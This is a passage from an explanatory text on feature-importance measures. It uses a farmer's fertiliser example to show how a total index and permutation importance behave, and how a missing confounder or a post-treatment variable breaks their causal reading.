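The total index gives little weight to cases whose treatment is easy to predict from the other inputs. For the farmer's plots, Var(X_j | X_-j) is 0.16 and the average of Δ² is 20, so the total index is 3.2. If the farmer fertilised 99% of irrigated plots and 1% of dry ones, it would fall to about 0.2, even though fertiliser would be just as effective. The permutation importance for m would still be 10. But only one irrigated plot in a hundred would lack fertiliser, so an estimate of fertiliser's effect on irrigated land would depend on very few unfertilised plots.

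The causal interpretation fails if the data lack an input that affects both the treatment and the outcome. If the farmer tends to fertilise well-drained plots and doesn't record drainage, some of the benefit of drainage will appear in m as an effect of fertiliser, and both measures can be positive even if fertiliser does nothing. The interpretation can also fail if the other inputs include a consequence of the treatment. Suppose fertiliser works only by making the crop taller by midsummer, and the model includes midsummer height. Fertiliser then adds nothing to the prediction once height is known, so both measures are zero even though fertiliser increases the harvest.
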